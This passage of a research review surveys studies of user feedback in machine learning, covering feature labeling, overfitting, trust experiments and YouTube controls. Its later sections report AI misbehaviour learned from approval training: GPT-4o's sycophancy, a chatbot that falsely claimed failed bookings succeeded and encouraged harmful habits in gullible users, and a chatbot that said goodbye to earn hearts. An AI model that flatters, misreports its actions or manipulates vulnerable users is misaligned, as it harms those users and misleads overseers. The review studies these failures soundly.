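| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

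In four of the five tasks, the benefit was smaller with 22 documents than with seven. The hurricane task was the extreme case because few of the news stories were about the hurricane. The model learned almost nothing from a handful of labels, but a person could immediately name the useful words.

The comparison somewhat favors word feedback, because both versions received the same number of labeled documents and the time spent judging words was not counted. Wu and colleagues also criticize this line of work for not using separate development and test sets. In another simulation, Raghavan and colleagues replaced the users' answers with words from written descriptions of ten news topics. This helped when seven documents had been labeled, but over the whole run of up to 42 documents it did slightly worse than labels alone.

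Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on a larger group of real users in *End-User Feature Labeling*. They recruited 43 people with no background in machine learning and showed each 24 newsgroup messages, already sorted into computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. The participants had 12 minutes to highlight any text that would help a program sort future messages.

They made about 32 suggestions each. About 40% of these were new to the program, such as the phrase "space shuttle", the word "cold" in combination with "flu", or a dollar sign together with "for sale". Das and colleagues gave the suggestions to three algorithms that learn only from labeled messages, and tested them on other messages. All three did significantly better with the suggestions than without. With only the suggestions about words the program already used, two of the three still improved significantly.

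The participants' words helped less than an oracle's, with gaps of up to about 10% in F1. Participants chose words related in meaning to the topic, while the oracle chose words that statistically separated the messages. The oracle's top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant picked. The word probably comes from the line that introduces a quotation in a reply, and it might be useless for medical messages from other sources. The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it chose its words using the whole collection, including the test set.

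The same suggestions could help one algorithm and harm another. Das and colleagues also tried methods that learn from unlabeled messages, typically by guessing their labels. One of them did well with the oracle's words, but with the participants' suggestions it did worse than a standard algorithm that ignored the suggestions. Another, which relied on the suggestions as its only guidance, did worst of all. A third scored highest of these methods with the participants' suggestions, though much of its advantage probably came from the unlabeled messages. Tests using only ideal answers would not have revealed these differences, and a team that saw only one of these results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about its users.

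### How users can overfit a model

One way users can cause overfitting is by trying out changes and keeping those that raise a score. Daee and colleagues point out that the data used to compute the score then becomes a second training set, even if the algorithm never trains on it. Users who adjust the penalty for each kind of error until a table of results looks right may overfit in the same way as users who change words.

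The other is double counting, when a user's answer partly repeats what the program has just shown her. Daee and colleagues measured this effect with a model that predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in their reviews. They trained it on only 500 reviews, fewer than the 824 words and phrases it used as inputs, and tested it on 4,649 others. They asked 48 people to indicate on sliders how likely each of 70 words was to matter, and analyzed the answers of 45. The sliders started at zero for 23 of these people and at the model's own estimates for the other 22.

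| Source of information | Average squared error on test reviews |
| --- | --- |
| Training reviews alone | 1.835 |
| Adding answers from sliders that started at zero | 1.749 |
| Adding answers from sliders that started at the model's estimate | 1.744 |
| The same answers, after correcting for the estimate | 1.705 |

People's answers reduced the error by about 5% without any correction. The correction brought the total reduction to about 7% and improved the predictions for each of the 22 people.

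The correction assumes that a person starts from the estimate on the screen and revises it in the light of what she knows, following the rules of probability. The program can then work backwards to find out what she added. It converts both probabilities into odds, p / (1 − p), and divides:

strength of the user's own evidence = odds of her answer / odds of the estimate

For the word "best", the model's estimate was 0.89 (odds of about 8.1) and the average answer was 0.90 (odds of 9). The ratio of the odds is only 1.1, so the answer added almost no information. A program that treated 0.90 as independent evidence would multiply the two odds and calculate a probability of nearly 99% that the word mattered. For "recommend", the estimate was 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74, a ratio of about 15, so people supplied information that the model had not learned from the 500 reviews.

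Not everyone reasons this way, as ten of the 22 said they had paid little attention to the estimates. The correction may also remove some agreement that didn't come from seeing the estimates. People who never saw them still gave answers that correlated with them at 0.33, since a person and a model can both use the word "great" as a sign of a good review. Among people who saw the estimates, the correlation was 0.46, and the correction reduced it to about zero. The predictions still improved, but a method that removed only the extra agreement might do better.

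### Health professionals and a diabetes model

Nurses and doctors should be able to offer more specialized knowledge than the meaning of "best". In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare workers to improve a model that predicted diabetes. The model used a public dataset of 768 women, with eight measurements for each, including blood pressure and body mass index. The data had obvious flaws, including an implausible number of zeros. Participants could exclude a measurement, limit its range of values, or have the program repair common faults automatically.

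One group saw explanations of the training data, such as how the values were distributed. Another saw explanations of the model, such as which measurements influenced it most, and a third saw both. Everyone had 15 minutes to raise the accuracy shown on the screen, which began at 80%. In the group that saw both, 89% succeeded, compared with 59% and 40% in the other two groups. The paper attributes the 59% to the group that saw explanations of the data, but the group sizes fit the reverse (59% is 16 of the 27 people who saw explanations of the model, and 40% is 10 of the 25 who saw explanations of the data). The final accuracy of these two groups did not differ significantly.

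In all three groups, changes that people made by hand were more likely to raise accuracy than automatic repairs. But people had chosen which to use, so the more capable ones may have preferred to work by hand. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) removed this problem by assigning people at random. Thirty-seven health professionals edited the data themselves, and another 37 could only review and select automatic repairs. After ten minutes, 84% of the manual group had raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of the automatic group. The manual group also succeeded in 71% of its attempts, compared with 51% for the automatic group, though working by hand took more clicks.

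It is unclear whether any of these models would have been better for new patients. EXMOS showed participants the model's accuracy on the test set, and Bhattacharya and colleagues used that same number to measure success. Participants could retrain the model repeatedly and were told to return to their best version before finishing. The later experiment also let people retrain repeatedly to maximize accuracy, and the paper does not describe any data kept out of that process. If a useless change has an even chance of raising the score, someone who tries five such changes has a 97% chance of seeing at least one improvement. The share of people who raised the score is therefore weak evidence that they improved the model.

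Luck alone is a less convincing explanation for the differences between groups, because in the later experiment the two groups retrained the model about equally often, yet the manual group did better. Some of their changes also make medical sense, since a blood pressure of zero in a living patient is a recording error. But working by hand gives people many more settings to try, and Daee and colleagues warn that greater freedom makes overfitting more of a problem. The manual group's higher score could therefore come from expertise, overfitting or both. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend that AI specialists oversee such changes and test the models thoroughly before wide use.

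Neither experiment included people without medical knowledge. If office workers with the same controls had raised the score just as often, that would suggest the participants' expertise contributed little to the improvement.

### When corrections help

The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. Pointing out words helped a great deal when the model had seven labeled documents. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a slight benefit turned into harm as the amount of data grew. However, Daee and colleagues' participants improved a model that had 500 reviews, while Wu and colleagues' participants, who were also judging words in reviews, made no clear difference to models that had 400.

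That difference is probably due to how participants could use their knowledge. Daee and colleagues' participants could make the model treat a word as more likely to matter, and the program weighed their answers against the data. They also had no running score to try to improve. Wu and colleagues' participants could only delete words, and the program applied their deletions whatever the data showed. Information about which words matter can also help a linear model with more words than reviews more than it helps a random forest that already works reasonably well.

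People contribute most when asked about something they understand and the data cannot yet show. For example, they know that the word "recommend" is informative in a product review, and a nurse knows which measurements are impossible. They are poor at guessing statistical quirks, such as the word "writes" being informative, so there is little reason to ask about those.

The result can also depend on the comparison group. Most of these experiments compared a model that had people's help with one that had less or none. In the EluciDebug experiment, both groups worked for half an hour, which is closer to the choice a user faces. The label-only group took about ten seconds per label, while the full-version group took about 17 seconds per action. Raghavan and colleagues had found that people judged words much faster than they assigned labels, but their participants only had to say yes or no to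 words the program had chosen. EluciDebug's users had to find the words themselves.

Held-out tests reduce the conflict but do not remove it. The most impressive figures for health professionals come from scores they were trying to raise, and Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that such a gain can disappear on new data. But Das and colleagues and Daee and colleagues both found real improvements on data their participants had not seen, and in both studies people gave their advice without watching a score change.

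These findings support asking about words early, when an email user's new folder contains only a few messages. The program could suggest some words, let her answer yes or no, and treat her answers as evidence that later messages can outweigh. Once she has filed a few hundred messages, another label would probably help more than another opinion about a word. All of these experiments used small models that sorted text or predicted a single value, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a company trains a large language model on thousands of people's ratings.

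## Experiments on how giving feedback changes trust and satisfaction

People who correct a model may come to like it because it improves or because they enjoy having a say. An ordinary experiment can't separate these two causes. In the EluciDebug experiment, for example, people's corrections changed the predictions, so anyone who liked the program may have liked it only because it sorted better.

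To isolate the effect of giving feedback, researchers collect corrections but stop them from affecting what people see. Some promise that the model will learn from the corrections later, then end the study before it does. Others use a sham update, telling people that the system has just learned from their feedback when it has not. In both designs the model performs equally well whether or not people give feedback, so its performance can't explain a difference in trust.

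A sham update deceives participants and denies them the usual reward of seeing their feedback work. Those who keep correcting the same kind of mistake may feel ignored. A withheld update avoids this, but participants then judge the model while expecting a better one.

### An email sorter that never learned

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments that withheld model updates from participants, with 180 online workers in each. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's email and judged whether a program that labels messages as hockey or baseball would help. Each read 20 messages with the program's predictions. A third gave the program no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named the three most useful words in each message. For half of each group, the program also explained each prediction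 by highlighting the three words that had influenced it most. The program would supposedly learn from the feedback after the twentieth message, but participants then filled in a questionnaire and saw no more predictions.

The first experiment used a weak model, trained on only 16 messages and 76.5% accurate. The table shows how many people agreed that they would be frustrated if they used it, with about 30 people in each cell:

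| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Feedback significantly reduced frustration, and explanations significantly increased it. Feedback also raised trust, while explanations lowered it. People who saw explanations but could not respond to them were the most frustrated. Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people who see a flaw to want to fix it. By that reasoning, feedback should have helped more when people saw explanations, but giving feedback by naming words reduced frustration by 25 percentage points with explanations and 27 without, and the statistical test found no interaction. Explanations probably annoyed people mainly by showing them how poor the model's reasons were.

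The second experiment used a better model, trained on 200 messages and 94.4% accurate. People were less frustrated overall, and neither feedback nor explanations made a significant difference to frustration. Trust depended on the combination of feedback and explanations. People who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who had neither the task nor an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the model needs it. In both experiments, nearly everyone said it was important to be able to give feedback, though this doesn't show how often they would give it.

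Many people expected the model to improve whether or not they had given it feedback. In the first experiment, the researchers showed participants a message that the model had mislabeled and asked what the model would do with it now. Of the people who had given feedback, 82% expected the right answer, but so did 53% of those who had given none. Some in the second group thought that such programs learn from their mistakes unaided. People who had given feedback had more reason to expect improvement, because applying their corrections later raised the weak model's accuracy to 83.6% when the feedback was labels and 86.2% when it was words. The better model gained less than 1.5 points with either kind of feedback.

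These expectations make the rise in trust harder to interpret. People rated their trust and frustration while imagining using the model on their boss's email, and those who had given feedback had reason to imagine an improved version. They also rated whether the model "is able to" tell hockey from baseball. For the weak model, people who had named words gave lower ratings than people who had given no feedback. So the group that trusted the model more also thought it was less accurate. Perhaps naming words made people notice the model's current faults while giving them hope for the next version, but the experiment did not test this.

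### Correcting boxes around faces

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that giving feedback lowered users' trust. The researchers asked 153 online workers to check 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand and included mistakes in 18 photographs. All participants said whether the boxes in each photograph were right or wrong. One group also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections after each round of 30 photographs, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. Over the three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed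 at 80% for the rest.

People who corrected boxes trusted the system less and underrated its accuracy, whether or not its accuracy improved. The effect was fairly small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it did not. Studies of human teams had found a similar pattern, in which people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input and less when the leader ignored it.

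Honeycutt and colleagues think correcting errors makes them more memorable, since fixing a wrong box takes more time and effort than approving a right one. This could matter a good deal for trust, because Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

However, the people who corrected boxes did more work than the others and, unlike them, believed that the system was learning from it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. Their first experiment repeated the face task with 107 people and kept the system's accuracy at 80% throughout. Some people only judged the photographs, while others also corrected the boxes. In each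 group, some people heard that the system would update and others heard that their answers were for quality control.

Believing in the updates made no significant difference to any of the ratings. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had changed for the worse, but they did not trust it significantly less or give significantly lower estimates of its accuracy. The accuracy result was borderline (reported p = 0.050), and the researchers counted it as not significant.

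The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That finding comes from the 2020 study, because the system never improved in the 2026 one. The new experiment also reuses the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication. With about 27 people per group, it could easily have been too small to detect a small effect on trust, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding. But the evidence that correcting boxes lowers trust still comes mainly from the 2020 study.

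### Choosing words in textbook passages

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used text, with 144 online workers in one and 94 computer science students in the other. Participants read 45 passages that a real model had labeled as history or computer science, with 80% accuracy. They also saw the five words that had most influenced each label. Honeycutt and colleagues had altered the model so that it treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence of history, which gave participants some faults to find. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the model's labels and rated its words, and a third also edited and reordered the list of words. The two feedback groups waited through fake updates between rounds.

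In both experiments, feedback made no significant difference to people's trust, to their estimates of the model's accuracy, or to how relevant they found its words. Yet participants in every group thought the model had become more accurate by the last round, including those who had no reason to think it was learning. The online workers all saw the passages in the same order, which could have made the model look better towards the end, but the researchers varied the order for the students and got the same result. In the earlier work with faces, participants generally thought the system was getting worse.

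These false impressions are a problem for any team that asks users whether an update has helped, because users may report an improvement or a decline in a model that has not changed. The team could detect this by asking the same question of a comparison group that doesn't receive the update.

### Adjusting a forecast by two points

People seem to value control even when they have very little of it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

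In a laboratory study with 288 people, only 32% chose a model's forecasts over their own judgment if they had to accept the forecasts unchanged. If they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model. An online study with 816 people varied the limit. In that study, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2. People with the 2-percentile limit adjusted the forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles. People who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately overall, because more of them relied on the model instead of their own worse judgment.

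A third study, with 818 people, measured satisfaction directly. For the first ten forecasts, the researchers assigned people to accept the model's figures, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who could adjust the figures were more satisfied than people who could not, and limiting the adjustments made no difference to satisfaction. But people who could adjust freely made significantly less accurate forecasts than those who had to accept the model's.

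Being able to adjust the forecasts also seems to have improved people's opinion of the model. When they chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30% of the people who could adjust the model's earlier forecasts chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had to accept them. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may exist because people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they had not found out how inaccurate their own would have been.

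Adjusting a forecast changes it immediately, and the person who adjusts it benefits if the change is right. Correcting a label to train a model may help with later cases, but the user has to trust that it will. The preference for adjustable forecasts also extends to those made by people. In another study by the same researchers, the share of people willing to use another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when they could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles.

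### Sliders that do nothing

If two points of control are enough, people might be satisfied with just believing they have control. Psychologists have long suggested that even an illusory choice can benefit people, as Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) recount. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested this idea on social media feeds by giving people a slider that supposedly selected posts by popularity. For some people, the slider only shuffled the posts. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When a slider did something unexpected, they often blamed themselves.

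The useless slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, but a larger study found almost no effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) analyzed ratings from 762 American adults who had browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, or none. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on the same scale. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users copied more of the original method and also found only small effects.

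Hsu and colleagues also tested why a fake control might increase satisfaction. They gave one group a button that swapped the first two threads in the feed, to see whether people simply enjoy clicking things. They gave another group a shuffled feed and no slider, to see whether shuffling makes a feed more interesting. Neither increased satisfaction much. People who had a slider but didn't move it were no more satisfied either. Only those who moved it were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control, which fits the idea that they expected it to work. But participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have been easier to please. The researchers adjusted for some differences, such as experience with social media, but could not rule this out.

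The original effect may have been larger because the fake slider was of some use. Vaccaro and colleagues showed people only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up new ones. In the later study, people could scroll for the full minute with or without a slider. Researchers who use a sham control have to check whether it does something else that people like.

### Does subjectivity explain the disagreement?

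Honeycutt and colleagues propose that feedback lowers trust when there is an objectively right answer, but does no harm, or even helps, when the answer is partly a matter of opinion. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so a person who redraws the box is correcting the machine's error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so a person who edits the list may feel that she is teaching the model her own judgment. They note that many studies with favorable results involved recommendations, which depend on taste. In several of those studies, though, the feedback changed the recommendations, so people may have been responding to better ones.

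The idea is plausible but does not fit all the results. Deciding whether a passage comes from a history textbook, or whether a message is about hockey, is as objective as deciding whether a photograph contains a face. Yet people who corrected labels on the textbook passages trusted the model about as much as people who gave no feedback, and people who corrected labels on the weak email sorter trusted it more. The forecasts in the student studies also had right answers, the students' actual test scores, although participants could not know them when they made their adjustments. Whether an error is obvious at the time may matter more than whether the question has a right answer.

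Naming words raised trust in the weak email sorter, but editing words had no effect on trust in the textbook model. Subjectivity can't explain this either, because both tasks involved the same kind of opinion about the same kind of model. One difference is that the email participants never saw whether their feedback had worked, while the textbook participants went through two supposed updates before rating their trust.

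The work that each error causes could explain the face results even if subjectivity played no part. People who redrew boxes did extra work only when the system was wrong. When there are only two possible labels, correcting one takes hardly more effort than saying it is wrong. People who edited words could edit them in every passage, including those the model had labeled correctly, so their extra work was not tied to its mistakes. This explanation agrees with Honeycutt and colleagues' suggestion that effort makes errors memorable.

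Explanations may also account for the different results, because the textbook model gave reasons for its labels and the face system did not. People may forgive a wrong label when the highlighted words seem sensible, but they had no similar reason to forgive a box drawn around a lamp. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that they never varied subjectivity within a single task. A direct test could give everyone the same photographs and drawing tool, then ask some people to correct boxes around faces and others to correct boxes around the most eye-catching part of the picture. Both groups would put in similar effort and see no explanations, so any remaining difference in trust would be better evidence that subjectivity affects trust.

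The experiments with faces, emails and textbooks required everyone in a feedback group to give feedback, so they don't show what happens when people can choose whether to respond. Someone who corrects only the errors that bother her may resent the work less, or may remember those errors better. People may also choose to give no feedback. In Hsu and colleagues' main experiment, where using the slider was optional, about 30% of the people who had one used it.

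## What deployed systems show

Outside an experiment, nobody has to give feedback, and few people do. A company with millions of users can still collect a lot of feedback and train a model on it. Outsiders see much less and rely on volunteers who share their data, public collections of conversations, and whatever companies choose to publish.

### Four buttons on YouTube

YouTube lets people reject a recommended video in several ways. In 2022 Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, tested whether doing so makes any difference. According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos.

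Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that Mozilla randomly assigned people to groups. Depending on the group, clicking the button sent YouTube a "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history" signal. For a control group, it sent nothing.

Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each with a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later, and marked the pairs that were too similar. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, "Remove from watch history" 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

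Unwanted recommendations were fairly rare even in the control group. Mozilla trained a model to judge similarity and estimated that about 23 in 1,000 of that group's later recommendations resembled a given rejected video. Preventing 43% of these would leave about 13. This is only a rough guide, because the 43% comes from pairs that an early version of the model had picked out for checking. The estimate is also for a single rejected video, so someone who has rejected dozens will see more similar recommendations.

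Mozilla concluded that YouTube's controls are inadequate, but that judgment partly depends on what each button is meant to do. "Don't recommend channel" is meant to block one channel, and it prevented roughly three-quarters of the recommendations from that channel, which fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because people kept watching the channel, though Mozilla doubts that this explains all of them. The technology news site Fudzilla reported YouTube's objection that the researchers had misunderstood how the tools work. It also reported that 27.6% of participants said the tools had stopped the bad recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's summary that people feel the controls change nothing.

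Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but people who install an extension to investigate YouTube are probably less happy with the site than most users. The audit is also four years old, and YouTube may treat these signals differently now.

Mozilla also tested whether an easier button would attract more feedback. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button took one. People who could see the new button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who could not. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave far more feedback than the rest. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates fell to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant. Excluding people based on the outcome makes this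 a weaker test, but the result fits Blackwell's idea that people take part when it takes little effort.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users when it should have been candid. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

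OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

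OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. The case is therefore weaker evidence about thumbs data than people often assume, though it is better evidence about how a company can miss the problem.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and others worried about its change in tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

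OpenAI had thus relied on users' approval twice, first to train the model and then to decide whether to release it. If people tend to approve of flattery, asking for their approval again is unlikely to reveal that training has made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

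### How training on approval can reward flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Before the training, the model agrees with her 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time. The reward model gives each possible answer a score r, and training shifts the model towards high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its previous behavior. In the ideal case, the result is

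new probability = old probability × e<sup>βr</sup> / Z

Here β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0, a β of 1 raises agreement from 20% to 40%, and a β of 2 raises it to 65%. If the scores are reversed, a β of 2 lowers agreement to about 3%. The same procedure can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on which answers people have trained the reward model to prefer. Agreement also rises less if the model strongly favours corrections before training. If it starts at 1%, a β of 2 raises it to 7%.

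A reward model may not score agreeing answers higher on average, even if people choose them more often than correcting ones. The difference in average scores depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair to the correcting one. Suppose p is 60% for nine pairs and 1% for a tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer in that pair is dangerous. People choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so a reward model that fits the choices perfectly gives corrections the higher average score.

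Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model had scored it higher and less common on the rest.

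Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the rewards that would stop training from increasing sycophancy: subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of 1 cancels the advantage of agreeing and leaves agreement at 20%. However, the penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement, including soft agreement that looks like neutrality, and a model in training may learn to exploit the program's mistakes. They did not train a model with the penalty.

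### How much people prefer to be agreed with

Researchers at Meta measured this preference in three collections of human choices between answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. In validation tests its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows how the answer that people preferred compared with the alternative:

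| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak and often appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. The collections differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, people on Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, people chose the less agreeable answer about 2 points more often.

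Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But training can magnify a weak preference. If 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer, its score is only about 0.2 higher. In the Sydney example, a β of 1 would then raise agreement from 20% to 23%, while a β of 10 would raise it to 65%. The effect of people's ratings depends on how hard the developer optimizes for them, which no one can tell from the ratings alone.

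How much ratings reward sycophancy may also depend on who gives them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward it more, because a person who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. This would be a particular problem with thumbs data, since users are always rating answers to their own questions. The three collections differ in too many other ways to test the idea.

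User profiles and memory, like feedback, can lead models to agree with users when they shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Stored notes save users from repeating themselves, but they may also contain clues to the answers those users would like.

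### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the ChatGPT update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed what might happen if a developer trained a model almost entirely on users' approval. The researchers used language models to play the users, and after each round of conversations they trained the chatbot to produce more of what the users had rated highly and less of what they had rated poorly.

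In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or another ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. During training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage those habits.

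Most real people would presumably object to such advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% while behaving well with everyone else. It identified them from background details in the conversation, which originally implied that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held with other kinds of details.

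Two obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the encouragement of harmful habits, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings and left it steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. The ChatGPT update later passed its automated tests too, but none of those tests checked for the problem.

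Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give harmful behavior good ratings. Their results show that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are. They repeated the experiments with models from another developer, including one several times larger, and got the same pattern. They did not test real users, partly because giving people harmful advice would be unethical.

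### Hearts for a chatbot

Meta tested a way of learning from user reactions on real users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can press on a message and leave a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

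They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot. The table shows how much weight each version's training gave to hearts, where helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and how the results compared with the baseline:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
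| Moderate | 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The number of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages that say goodbye are twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version had learned to say goodbye unprompted, sometimes turn after turn when the user typed something unclear.

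In Han and colleagues' results, the chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores both fell while hearts increased, although the moderate version lost little helpfulness. They nevertheless say in their introduction that the chatbot maintained its helpfulness and safety. The increases in hearts are also small in absolute terms, with the 28% rise equal to about 280 more hearts per million messages and the 9.7% rise equal to 97 more. The significance test treats every message as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the reported p-value of 0.034 overstates the evidence for the smaller increase.

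Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. The correlation may only mean that people who like a chatbot both leave hearts and come back, so it doesn't show that training a chatbot to get more hearts will make users more satisfied in the long run.

Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, point to a similar gap between what people like at the time and what serves them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the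 flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

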